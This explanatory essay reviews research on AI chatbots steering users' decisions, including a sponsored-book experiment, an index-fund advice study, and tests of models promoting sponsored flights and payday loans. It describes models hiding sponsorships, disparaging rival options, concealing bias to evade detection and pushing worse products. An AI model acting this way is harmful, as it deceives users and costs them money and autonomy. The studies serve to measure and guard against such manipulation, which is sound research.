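# Manipulation by AI decision aids: how the risk changes with the stakes and complexity of the decision

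## Decision aids, manipulation and over-reliance

A decision aid is a system that gives a person information or a recommendation but leaves the choice to them. Examples include a shopping chatbot that names three pairs of headphones and software that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor. Manipulation by such an aid is influence that bypasses or weakens the user's reasoning, often to serve a hidden aim. That aim can come from the company that builds the aid, an advertiser who pays for it, or an outsider who tampers with the system. Philosophers have worked on what makes an influence manipulative, while psychologists and computer scientists have mostly measured how often people follow wrong advice, which is a narrower question. The damage bad advice does depends a good deal on what the user stands to lose in the decision and how hard it is to tell that the advice is bad.

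### Aids that recommend and aids that act

*Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveyed more than 100 papers in which people made decisions with help from AI. The tasks ranged from picking music to diagnosing disease and predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Usually the system offers a prediction or recommendation, and the person follows or ignores it. In the riskier fields, developers often prefer this to full automation because a person can still reject a bad recommendation.

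An autonomous decision aid, usually called an agent, also carries out the choice, for example by buying headphones or booking a flight. A user can reject a manipulated recommendation, but may not see what an agent has chosen until the receipt arrives. An agent that asks for confirmation before it pays falls between the two, and resembles a recommending aid only to the extent that the user reads what it proposes. Almost all the research on reliance concerns aids that recommend. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three frameworks for judging whether people rely on AI well, all of which assume that the human makes the final decision.

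### Error, steering and manipulation

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a cheap printer for occasional use, and it recommends one that costs $60 more than an equally good rival. This may be an honest error, caused by an old price list for example. Or it may be steering, which is a push towards an option chosen by someone other than the user, such as a manufacturer that has paid for its printers to come first. Steering is not always manipulative. If the chatbot labels the printer as sponsored and describes it accurately, the user can give the recommendation less weight. Steering becomes manipulation when the chatbot conceals the payment and invents a shortage to hurry the user.

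The buyer loses $60 in each case. Across many buyers, however, honest errors may favour different brands at different times, while steering errors all favour the same party, which has no reason to fix them.

Manipulation contrasts with rational persuasion, which influences people through relevant facts and reasons they can examine. Philosophers disagree about where to draw the line between them. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally shapes a person's decision by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides, and the target is not aware of the influence and could not easily become aware of it. This definition excludes persuasion and coercion, which happen in the open, and includes deception as the special case in which the manipulator plants a false belief. Nudges change the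 setting of a choice to push people towards one option without removing the others, and only some of them count as manipulation on this view. A nutrition label does not, whereas placing healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly does, though it may still be justified.

The trouble is that some manipulation is not hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, which the target usually recognizes. Susser and colleagues suspect that such cases are failed attempts at covert influence, since a person who spots the influence can take it into account. That reply seems too quick, because people do notice guilt trips and give in to them anyway.

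Robert Noggle's account of manipulation does not require secrecy. In a 1996 paper, Noggle proposed that beliefs, desires and emotions have norms, and that manipulating someone means trying to make theirs fall short of those norms. A belief falls short if it is false, attention if it dwells on something of little relevance to the choice, and an emotion if it does not fit the situation. The invented printer shortage involves a false belief, and a long passage on the misery of a missed deadline might involve misplaced attention and an unfitting emotion. This account had trouble with pressure, because nagging does not clearly give anyone a faulty belief or feeling. Noggle's book *Manipulation* (2025) therefore widens the idea into the Mistake Account, which holds that manipulation induces a mistake, either a faulty mental state or a choice against one's own better judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia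 of Philosophy notes that it is still an open question whether pressure really works through the second kind of mistake.

If manipulation has to be hidden, clearly disclosing who paid for a decision aid's recommendation removes much of it. But on Noggle's view, even a fully labelled recommendation can manipulate by stirring up a fear the facts do not warrant.

An algorithm might test thousands of page layouts and messages and keep those that raise sales. Some of these could be tactics that anyone would call manipulative if a human had chosen them with intent. Some philosophers therefore drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, and others speak only of "manipulation-like" influence. For Michael Klenk, manipulation is a kind of carelessness in which the influencer disregards whether the method shows the target any actual reasons. Another option is to blame a designer who took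 too little care. The definition at the start of this section requires no intent, and the user's loss is the same whether or not anyone intended it.

Experiments need something measurable, so *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), separates harm in the process from harm in the outcome. The process is harmful whenever someone tries to bypass the target's reasoning, even if the attempt fails. The outcome is harmful only if the attempt changes what the target believes or does in a way that goes against their interests. A health app that frightens users into a screening they need would cause process harm but not outcome harm. Not everyone agrees with Susser and colleagues that process harm is about autonomy. The philosopher Sarah Buss has argued that a manipulated person still makes a choice, and that much of ordinary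 life, including courtship, involves manipulation that nobody would want to give up.

Each harm has its own measure. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, and efficacy is how much people's beliefs or actions change as a result. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, in which they either told a model to use manipulative tactics for a covert goal or gave it only the covert goal. Propensity did not consistently predict efficacy, so counting manipulative phrases in a transcript is a poor way to estimate how much the conversation changed anyone's beliefs or actions. The paper acknowledges that the efficacy measure also includes changes of mind produced by honest arguments.

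### Stakes and complexity

The stakes of a decision depend on how large and how irreversible its consequences are. Price alone is a bad guide to the stakes, since a $900 television that the shop will take back within a month puts less at risk than a $300 nonrefundable ticket. It also matters who bears the loss. When a doctor follows a bad recommendation, the patient suffers, and when a loan officer does, the applicant may. Lai and colleagues class most tasks in law, medicine, finance and education as high-stakes and most leisure tasks as low-stakes, and warn that findings about reliance in low-stakes tasks may not apply to high-stakes ones.

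People act on the perceived stakes of a decision, meaning the consequences they believe it has, and an experimenter can change these without changing the real stakes. Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, asked participants to diagnose a bone disease in cartoon creatures built from blocks, with an AI's suggestions on screen. One group read that the disease was mild and that good work would earn a bonus of £1.50. The other read that it was life-threatening and that the bonus was £4.50, with a stricter threshold for keeping it. The real stakes were identical, since the creatures were fictional and everyone eventually received £4.50, yet the second group followed wrong advice more often. Outside the laboratory, people can also perceive the stakes as lower than they are. A free trial that renews into a yearly contract seems inconsequential at sign-up, and the seller benefits from maintaining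 that impression.

Complexity is how hard it is for the decider to work out or check which option is best. It grows with the number of options and attributes to compare, uncertainty about the future, and the effort needed to check. Two packs of the same batteries differ in little but price, while health insurance policies differ in dozens of clauses whose value depends on illnesses the buyer may never have. Raees and Papangelis describe people as weighing the effort of checking against the value of a right answer, so they are more likely to check an AI's suggestion for an email to their boss than its guess at the mood of a tweet. People who lack expertise rely more on the aid as the task gets harder.

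Lai and colleagues distinguish tasks in which human judgement supplies the right answer, such as whether a photograph shows a horse, from tasks in which the answer depends on processes outside human judgement, such as whether a borrower will repay. In some tasks of the second kind, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, people do little better than chance, so users will mostly miss the fault in bad advice even if they examine it closely.

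Other decisions have no right answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that this is often true of personal and moral advice. In those cases, nobody can score a choice as a mistake without assuming what the person ought to want. Experimenters can avoid this problem by using a dominated option, one that leaves the chooser worse off than an available alternative whatever happens. For example, if an aid recommends the more expensive of two identical products, the advice is wrong for everybody.

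Stakes and complexity do not have to rise together. Whether to wire one's savings to a stranger is a simple decision with high stakes, while choosing a wine from a list of two hundred is hard even though little depends on the choice.

### From advice-taking to reliance

Psychologists studied advice long before they studied AI, and much of that work used the judge-advisor experiment. A participant, the judge, makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final one. The weight of advice is how far the judge moves toward the adviser's estimate, as a fraction of the gap between the first two estimates. If the first estimate is 100, the advice 200 and the final answer 150, the weight is 0.5. Studies of advice from algorithms had conflicting results. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported "algorithm aversion": people who had seen an algorithm make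 mistakes avoided it even when using it was the better choice. Their tasks included forecasting how students would do in a degree programme.

In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported "algorithm appreciation", a preference for algorithmic over human judgement, in tasks such as guessing a person's weight from a photograph. This finding and algorithm aversion can both be true, since the aversion showed up in people who had watched the algorithm fail. This matters for manipulation because a user who never learns that a recommendation was bad gets no such warning. The systems in this older literature were also very different from today's chatbots. In the survey by Lai and colleagues, simple statistical models were more common than deep neural networks, and in some studies the researchers wrote the "AI" output by hand. Participants typically saw a label or a number, sometimes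 with an explanation, and few of the systems could respond to objections.

The weight of advice measures how far people shift their judgment toward the advice, but not whether they were right to do so. Newer studies therefore examine over-reliance (following the aid when it is wrong) and under-reliance (rejecting it when it is right). One source of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it oneself. Researchers need to observe what people do, not just ask how much they trust a system. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated reliance on an AI correlated only moderately with how often they followed its advice (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation in how often they did so.

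Most experiments still use the old three-step design, in which a person makes an initial judgement, receives advice, and then makes a final judgement. In a hypothetical example of what this design can measure, a person answers ten yes-or-no questions with an aid that is right on six.

| Aid | First answer | Final answer | Decisions | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 3 | Agreed throughout |
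| Right | Wrong | Right | 2 | Switched to good advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 1 | Rejected good advice |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 1 | Held firm against bad advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 2 | Gave way to bad advice |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 1 | Made the same error as the aid |

(Two more patterns are possible, in which the person first agrees with the aid and then moves away from it. Neither occurs here.)

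The person had six right answers both before and after the advice, but the aid turned two wrong answers into right ones and two right answers into wrong ones. Accuracy alone doesn't show these changes. Over-reliance is three out of four, because the final answer was wrong on three of the four questions where the aid was wrong. Under-reliance is one out of six.

The over-reliance figure is a little unfair to the aid, though. On one of those three questions the person was wrong from the start, and the advice changed nothing. Two further rates avoid this by counting only the questions on which the person first disagreed with the aid:

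- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the person switches, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the aid was right. Here it is 2 out of 3, or 67%.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases in which the person holds firm, out of those where the person was right at first and the aid was wrong. Here it is 1 out of 3, or 33%.

Higher is better for both rates. The invented person is not unusual. In the two groups that Johnson tested, median RAIR was 0.61 and 0.67, and median RSR was 0.42 and 0.33. RSR matters more for manipulation, because it describes what people do when they have the right answer and the aid pushes them toward a wrong one.

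A change to the aid can improve one rate and worsen the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared several ways of explaining an AI's advice. Explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with explanations based on features of the case, but lowered RSR by between 1% and 25% compared with no explanation. Participants had become more willing to follow the aid, whether its advice was right or wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found something similar. Explanations improved overall reliance by two to four percentage points, but people overrode wrong advice about as often with them (37.7%) as without them (40.0%).

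These measures have limits that matter particularly for manipulation. They can be used only when the right answer is known, and the rates also require people to give an answer before they see the AI's advice. Many people ask a chatbot because they have not yet formed a view, so they have no initial judgement to keep or abandon. Measuring how steering affects them requires a control group that received neutral information or advice. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used people with no expertise in the task, and most looked at one-off encounters, whereas someone may consult the same chatbot for years.

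### A simple accounting of harm

The following accounting is this text's own and not an established measure. It puts a rough figure on the harm in the outcome:

**harm = number of decisions × share steered × extra share of people moved × share not reversed × loss per wrong choice**

The share steered is the fraction of decisions in which the aid pushes the option someone else has chosen. The extra share of people moved is the percentage who pick the worse option after steered advice minus the percentage who pick it in a control group. If 70% pick it after steered advice and 30% would pick it anyway, the extra share is 40 percentage points. The share not reversed is the fraction of wrong choices that nobody returns, cancels or corrects.

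Two invented cases show how the stakes affect the harm. Both assume that the aid attempts to steer every decision and that no wrong choice is reversed. In the first, a shopping aid is used for a million purchases, leads an extra 40% of buyers to a wrong choice, and costs each of them $2. The harm is 1,000,000 × 0.40 × $2, or $800,000. In the second, a medical aid is used for a thousand treatment decisions, leads an extra 10% of them to go wrong, and each wrong treatment costs $50,000. The harm is 1,000 × 0.10 × $50,000, or $5 million. The medical aid does more than six times as much harm, although it is a quarter as effective at changing choices and is used for a thousandth as many decisions. The shopping aid would have to be used for 6.25 million purchases to do the same harm.

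Higher stakes increase the loss from each wrong choice, and a high-stakes mistake often cannot be undone. Complexity can add to the risk because a user who cannot check the advice may be easier to sway, and is also less likely to discover the mistake in time to return the product or change the treatment. An agent that acts for the user does not have to persuade anyone, so it can change the outcome for nearly everyone who would otherwise have chosen differently.

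The total doesn't show how the loss is spread. In the shopping case 400,000 people lose $2 each, and few will notice or complain, while in the medical case 100 people lose $50,000 each, or their health. The small losses still matter because, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, low-level harm to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to a society. The total also leaves out harm in the process, so an aid that tries to manipulate a million people and sways none of them scores zero.

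## Choosing a book with a chatbot that favours sponsored titles

Picking a free novel is a low-stakes decision, since a reader who dislikes the book can stop after a chapter. The choice is also hard to judge in advance, because readers can't know whether they will enjoy a book until they have read some of it. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) used this decision in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* to measure how far a chatbot can steer shoppers towards promoted products, and whether they notice.

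### The experiments

The researchers ran two experiments in January and February 2026 and registered their predictions in advance. The 2,012 participants lived in the United States and read eBooks at least weekly. Each picked one book from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles, with an average price of $7.40, and expected to receive it free. Of the books it showed, the system marked a random fifth as sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore no better or worse than the others on average, and people who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

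One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The other four talked to a chatbot, which showed five books per search and ran on one of five leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. These four groups differed in how the chatbot promoted the sponsored book:

- **Placement:** the sponsored book came first, but every book kept its catalogue description.
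- **Persuasion:** the chatbot wrote its own description of each book. Its instructions were to push the sponsored one strongly and never mention the sponsorship.
- **Labelled persuasion:** the chatbot pushed just as hard, but participants read a warning that it would promote some books, and those books carried a "Sponsored" label.
- **Concealed persuasion:** the chatbot had to persuade without arousing suspicion, and to keep its descriptions similar in length.

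Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score below is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero for anyone who reported no bias. Participants also chose between keeping their book and taking $1 in cash. They made that choice again after the researchers told them which books were sponsored.

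| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection score | Kept the book at first | Kept it after the debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chat, placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Chat, persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Chat, labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
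| Chat, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

### Why placement did little and talk did much

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference by itself, and the gap between the two placement groups is small enough to be chance. Telling the chatbot to persuade added another 34 percentage points. Participants in the placement groups could swipe past the first book and compare all five by their catalogue descriptions. When the chatbot was told to persuade, it described both the sponsored book and its rivals, and the researchers had asked participants not to look anything up elsewhere. Anyone who wanted to compare the books therefore had to rely largely on text written to favour the sponsored one.

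Salvi and colleagues sorted the chatbots' tactics into eleven types and used three AI models to find them in the 1,207 persuasion conversations. The chatbots used superlatives or emotional language for sponsored books 96 percentage points more often than for the others. The gap was 65 points for tying the book to the reader's stated tastes and 43 points for praising its reception in ways nobody could verify from the catalogue. Demonstrably false praise was rare, with a gap of 3 points.

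Chatbots attached caveats or warnings to non-sponsored books 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones, and 42 points more often gave them a flat description that offered no reason to be interested. In the persuasion group, descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer.

Making the other books sound worse seems to have influenced readers more than praising the sponsored one. Caveats about the other books and flat descriptions of them were most strongly associated with a sponsored choice, followed by appeals to the reader's tastes. Superlatives were not associated with it, but the chatbots used them so uniformly that an association would have been hard to detect. These correlations may not be causal, because the chatbots chose their tactics in response to each reader. Some readers may have prompted more caveats and also been easier to persuade.

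The chatbot was less effective when it concealed its bias. It could no longer describe rival books much more briefly than sponsored ones, and the gap between the two in flat descriptions fell from 42 points to 8. The share of people choosing a sponsored book fell from about 41 points above the 20% baseline to about 21 points above it. But hardly anyone detected the bias. The 14.6% who reported it are statistically indistinguishable from the share in the placement groups, where people who reported bias mostly named the wrong books. Under ordinary persuasion, the few people who noticed bias named the right books about 80% of the time.

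### Why the "Sponsored" labels failed

With the labels and the warning together, the share of people choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8, so the labels and warning may have helped somewhat. Even with a fall of 15.2 points, about 46% of people would still have chosen a sponsored book. The comparison is also slightly weakened because the labelled group took part about two weeks after the unlabelled one.

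Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the label but did not use it to discount what the chatbot told them. I would add that a label on one book does not correct the descriptions of the other four. A reader who distrusts the sponsored title still has to choose among alternatives that the chatbot has made sound dull or unsuitable. The chatbots used nearly the same tactics with labels as without them, and sometimes presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

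Some participants may not have cared who was promoting a free book. About 60% of the labelled group said they had noticed no bias, despite the warning, but some of them may not have counted openly declared promotion as bias. If so, the detection score understates how many people knew about the promotion.

### Manipulation, ordinary selling or a trivial loss

One can reasonably argue that little went wrong here. People in the persuasion group kept their books about as often as people in the search group, were as confident that the book suited them, and rated the experience higher (4.16 against 3.85 out of 5). Of the roughly 152 people in the persuasion group who first kept their book, only 26 switched to the cash after the debriefing. Shop assistants also praise whatever the shop wants to sell. The stakes were tiny, since about two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to their book, and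 in a pilot almost everyone preferred two dollars.

The chatbot was instructed to present itself as a shopping assistant and hide its aim, whereas a customer in a shop knows who pays the assistant. This concealment fits Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation as hidden influence. The labelled version disclosed the aim, but on Noggle's account it could still manipulate, because one-sided caveats and unverifiable praise can leave the reader with false beliefs about the books.

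The keep rates are also weaker evidence of satisfaction than they seem. A pitch that sells someone a book can also inflate what they think it is worth. The rates cover each whole group, including the 39% of the persuasion group who chose an unsponsored book, so any regret among the readers who were steered would be partly hidden. The debriefing led about 17% of those who had kept their book in the persuasion group to give it up, compared with about 8% in the search group. Nobody found out whether people enjoyed the books, because a logistical problem led the researchers to pay participants the retail price instead of sending the books.

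Akbulut and colleagues distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome. The harm in the process seems clear to me here, at least where the chatbot hid the sponsorship. The harm in the outcome is unproven and probably small. If each steered reader lost 50 cents' worth of enjoyment, a million such choices would cost readers about $172,000. Writers of the unsponsored books might lose more. Readers chose unsponsored titles 73% of the time with placement alone and 39% of the time under persuasion, partly because the chatbot described those titles unfavourably.

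A company could favour sponsored titles without learning whether its customers were worse off. *TourMart* (2026), a paper on AI travel agents, points out that the usual test of a sales message compares how many people book. A message that helps a traveller find a better trip and one that pushes a worse trip with a higher commission can produce the same number of bookings.

### Advertising in commercial chatbots

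Chatbot advertising grew quickly in 2026. According to OpenAI's October announcement, *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns on ChatGPT in a little over eight months, and ads were available in 89 countries. Ads appear only on the Free and Go plans, and not on accounts identified as belonging to under-18s, according to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*. The company has a strong incentive to expand the business. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reports advertising revenue goals of $2.5 billion in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030.

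OpenAI chooses ads partly by matching them to the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats, according to its page *Testing ads in ChatGPT*. OpenAI also promises there that ads "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you", and that they are labelled and visually separate from the answer. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom language model that interprets what the user wants over several turns and runs the auctions for ads.

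On that description, ChatGPT's ads resemble the placement conditions in the book experiment, which swayed few people. The large effects came when a sponsor shaped the advice itself, which OpenAI says it does not allow. Users have to trust the company on this, because, as Salvi and colleagues note, such systems are hard to audit without access to their objectives and logs.

OpenAI's Sponsored Agents, a newer format, come closer to the persuasion conditions. A user who clicks on an ad can start a conversation with an agent sponsored by the business. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of the format in September 2026, and a Korean news report, *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* (최, 2026), adds that the test involves some advertisers in the United States. OpenAI labels these conversations as advertising and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's own answers and the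 user's earlier chat.

In the experiment, the closest match to a chatbot opened from an ad is the condition labelled persuasion, in which most people still chose a sponsored book. The match is loose because someone who clicks on an ad knows the chatbot represents the advertiser, while the book chatbot acted as an adviser on the whole catalogue. The advertising technology firm Smartly offers a similar format on Meta's platforms and says it sells five times more than Meta's basic ads, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI and Smartly partnership is a glimpse at the future of ChatGPT*. The figure comes from the vendor, and people who open a chat with a seller may already have been readier to buy.

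Like OpenAI, Google puts advertising in its AI products. It extended ads to the desktop version of AI Overviews, its AI-written search summaries, in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by December, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026).

### How readily models favour a sponsor

In the book experiment, the chatbots had explicit instructions to persuade, and in the two unlabelled persuasion groups the instructions added that participants had consented to being deceived. A commercial model might get a vaguer hint and no statement about consent. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested a softer cue by having 23 models each play a booking assistant for a travel site that had sponsorship deals with some airlines. Most recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative.

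According to the marketing site Goodie's summary of the results, 18 of the 23 models chose the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast chose it 83% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.5 only 28%. But when Salvi and colleagues explicitly told Claude Opus 4.5 to promote sponsored books, 68% of its users chose one. A model that usually doesn't act on a hint to favour sponsored options may still promote them effectively when instructed to.

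Maier and colleagues repeated the flight test on ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500, while an unsponsored flight on a comparable schedule cost $500 to $700. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average (range 17% to 81%), and the OpenAI models recommended it 53% of the time. When the user asked to book the cheaper airline by name, the open-weight models still brought up the sponsored one in 42% of trials, and in 72% of those trials they did not clearly disclose the sponsorship. Asking first for a neutral comparison table almost eliminated the sponsored recommendations.

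The harm is easier to judge with these flights than with the books. A traveller who follows the advice wastes at least $500, unless they have some special reason to prefer the sponsored airline. But the tests measure only what models recommend and involve no human buyers. A price gap that large is also easier to spot than a slanted description of a novel.

Higher stakes did not make the models more careful. In another test, the user described being in financial distress, and so had far more to lose than someone choosing a novel. The models were told to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high interest. The open-weight models promoted such a loan or lender in 96% of trials, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200. These figures are not directly comparable with the flight results, because the instruction was more direct and the scoring counted any mention of a lender,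 even an unfavourable one. Still, each of the twelve models mentioned a lender in at least about four-fifths of trials.

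## Choosing between two index funds on a chatbot's advice

A reader steered towards a sponsored novel may still have enjoyed it, so the book experiment could not show that anyone was worse off. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) gave people a choice with a right answer. Two providers offered funds that tracked the same fictional stock-market index, and the researchers set the fees so that one provider's fund always paid out more. The other fund was therefore a dominated option, but it did not look worse because each fund had the lower charge on one of the two fees.

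### Two fees and one better fund

Each investor received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods, with 400 units worth £1. They first fixed an amount, x, to put into the index every period, and the rest went into a savings account that paid no interest. In each period the index had a 70% chance of rising by 30% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%. Investors saw the exact fees and chose a provider only after fixing x, so the advice could not change x, and the researchers could determine which provider was better for each investor.

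Both providers charged an order fee, β, on each purchase and a management fee, α, as a percentage of the fund's final value. Provider A charged 2 units and 9%. Provider B charged 6 units and 3%. An investor therefore bought x − β worth of the fund each period and kept a fraction 1 − α of what it grew into:

**payout from the fund = (x − β) × (1 − α) × growth**

Growth depends only on the index, so it is the same for both providers and cannot affect which is better. The investor's appetite for risk doesn't matter either. Provider A is better when

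(x − βA)(1 − αA) > (x − βB)(1 − αB)

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in x gives

βB(1 − αB) − βA(1 − αA) > x(αA − αB)

Since A has the higher management fee, αA − αB is positive, and dividing by it gives the rule:

**A is better when x < [βB(1 − αB) − βA(1 − αA)] / (αA − αB)**

With the fees in the experiment, the numerator is 6 × 0.97 − 2 × 0.91 = 4 and the denominator is 0.06, so the threshold is about 66.7 units. Before growth, someone investing 50 units keeps 48 × 0.91 = 43.68 with A and 44 × 0.97 = 42.68 with B, so A is better. Someone investing 100 units keeps 89.18 with A and 91.18 with B. The flat order fee takes a larger share of small contributions, while the management fee takes the same share of everyone's fund.

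A quicker way to check is to express the order fee as a percentage of the contribution and add the management fee. At 50 units, A costs 4% + 9% = 13% and B costs 12% + 3% = 15%. At 100 units, A costs 11% and B costs 9%. This shortcut ignores the small overlap between the two fees, but the overlap here is the same for both providers, so the one with the lower total is always the better choice. The sum is easy once an investor thinks of it, but only 63.7% of investors who had no advice chose the better provider, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

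Participants had little reason to choose carefully. The index grew by 18% a period on average, and at that rate choosing the wrong provider cost about 6p for someone investing 100 units and about 3p for someone investing 50.

### What the advice did

The researchers recruited participants online in April and May 2026. About 300 investors chose without advice. Another 600 had to consult a neutrally presented chatbot, 600 a chatbot presented as their bank's, and 600 another participant acting as a financial adviser. A smaller, exploratory group of 200 consulted people who said they worked as financial advisers. Each adviser, human or AI, was randomly assigned a provider to promote. The human advisers earned £2.50 if the investor chose that provider.

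The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Its instructions were to "subtly steer" investors who asked for a recommendation or seemed undecided, and never to mention that it was committed to one provider. It had to answer in at most three short sentences and avoid calculations unless the investor asked for a simple one, so most conversations did not include a calculation, which was the most useful check. When the researchers asked the same model to find the better provider for 1,000 randomly drawn amounts, it was right 99% of the time, so the bad advice did not come from a lack of ability.

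| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Finance professional | 82.2% | 38.4% |
| Lay adviser | 80.1% | 48.8% |

Compared with no advice, the neutral chatbot raised the share of right choices by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. The groups took part on different days and differed somewhat in occupation and region, but adjusting for such differences changed the estimates only slightly, to 21.6 and 30.2 points.

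Investors with a good chatbot did much better than those with no adviser, but investors did worse than if they had tossed a coin when one of the chatbot's instructions was changed. Nothing in the setting showed investors which version they had. Because each fund was cheaper on one fee, a chatbot could make a case for either without saying anything false. The fees came up in about 91% of the AI conversations.

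The results look different for large and small investors. Among those who put in at least 67 units, for whom provider B was better, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, but fewer than half did when a chatbot promoted the worse fund. The University of Bayreuth's press release on the study, titled *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026), suggests from this that AI can talk financially capable people out of correct choices they would otherwise have made.

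The large investors may not have understood the choice as well as that suggests. Among those who put in 66 units or less, only 28.1% chose A, the better fund for them, without advice, so about 72% also picked B. Greubel and colleagues suggest that many people simply look for the lower management fee, since it resembles the annual charge that real funds advertise. That habit leads to the right choice only for large contributions. Some of the large investors whom the chatbot misled had probably never worked out why B was better, which would have made them easier to persuade.

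Financial knowledge helped a little. Among people whom a chatbot pushed towards the worse fund, each extra correct answer on a four-question quiz about interest, inflation and risk was associated with a 4.9-percentage-point higher chance of choosing the better fund. People also resisted the chatbot more when the better fund's advantage was larger.

### Disclosing the bank's interest

Investors with the bank's chatbot learned that another participant represented the bank and would receive a bonus that depended on which provider the investors chose. This disclosure had no measurable effect, although the researchers expected it to make people more sceptical. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share choosing the better one was 0.8 percentage points higher with the bank's chatbot than with the neutral one. The margin of error allows for a protective effect of up to about 9 percentage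 points, which would still be far too small to offset the harm from the chatbot's promotion.

The disclosure was weak, however. Investors did not know how large the bonus was or which provider triggered it, and if they asked, the chatbot had to say it had no information about the amount or structure. A suspicious investor might guess that the recommended fund was the one that paid the bank, but that alone would not make it the worse fund. The useful response was to ignore the recommendation and compare the fees, which the investor had found difficult to begin with. A more specific notice, such as "your bank earns £2.50 if you choose Bellerophon" (one of the two made-up funds), might do more, although labels on individual sponsored books had only a small and uncertain effect.

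Greubel and colleagues would rather have firms check the recommendation itself. Under their proposed screen, a firm should not recommend a product that never pays more after fees than another with equivalent benefits, unless it records something about the client that reverses the ranking. This makes the firm do the arithmetic, which it can do easily. But the screen would catch only the clearest cases, because most real funds also differ in holdings or risk, and then neither is strictly worse.

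### Why the chatbot outperformed people

Human sellers recommend dominated products too. Greubel and colleagues cite research by Santosh Anagol, Shawn Cole and Shayak Sarkar, who found that insurance agents in India did so when commissions rewarded it. In the index fund experiment, human advisers were also effective, but the bank's chatbot beat the lay advisers by 9.9 points when both promoted the better fund and by 13.6 points when both promoted the worse one.

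Finance professionals came closer to matching the chatbots. With the two chatbots' results pooled, the AI led the professionals by 6.4 points when promoting the better fund, a weakly significant difference, and by 3.6 points when promoting the worse one, which could easily be chance. The professional group was small, and the researchers relied on participants' own descriptions of their jobs. The safest reading is that a cheap chatbot, which a bank can run for every customer at once, was about as good as a professional at selling a bad fund, and possibly better.

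None of the differences the researchers found in the transcripts explained the chatbots' advantage. Chatbots mentioned the fees more often than people did (91% of conversations against 81%) and wrote longer, more analytical messages, while people sounded warmer and more confident. Both kinds of adviser made clear recommendations at similar rates. Conversation length didn't explain the advantage either, since most investors sent a single message to either kind of adviser.

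A broader measure, overall persuasiveness, accounted for more of the gap between AI and human advisers. The researchers had GPT-5 mini read each transcript and rate the adviser's persuasiveness from 1 to 9, without telling it which advisers were human. Chatbots averaged 6.22 and people 4.73, and each extra rating point was associated with a 6.6-percentage-point higher chance that the investor chose the promoted fund. Controlling for this rating shrank the gap from 12.2 percentage points to 2.2, which was not statistically significant. Adding the language measures raised it to 6.3.

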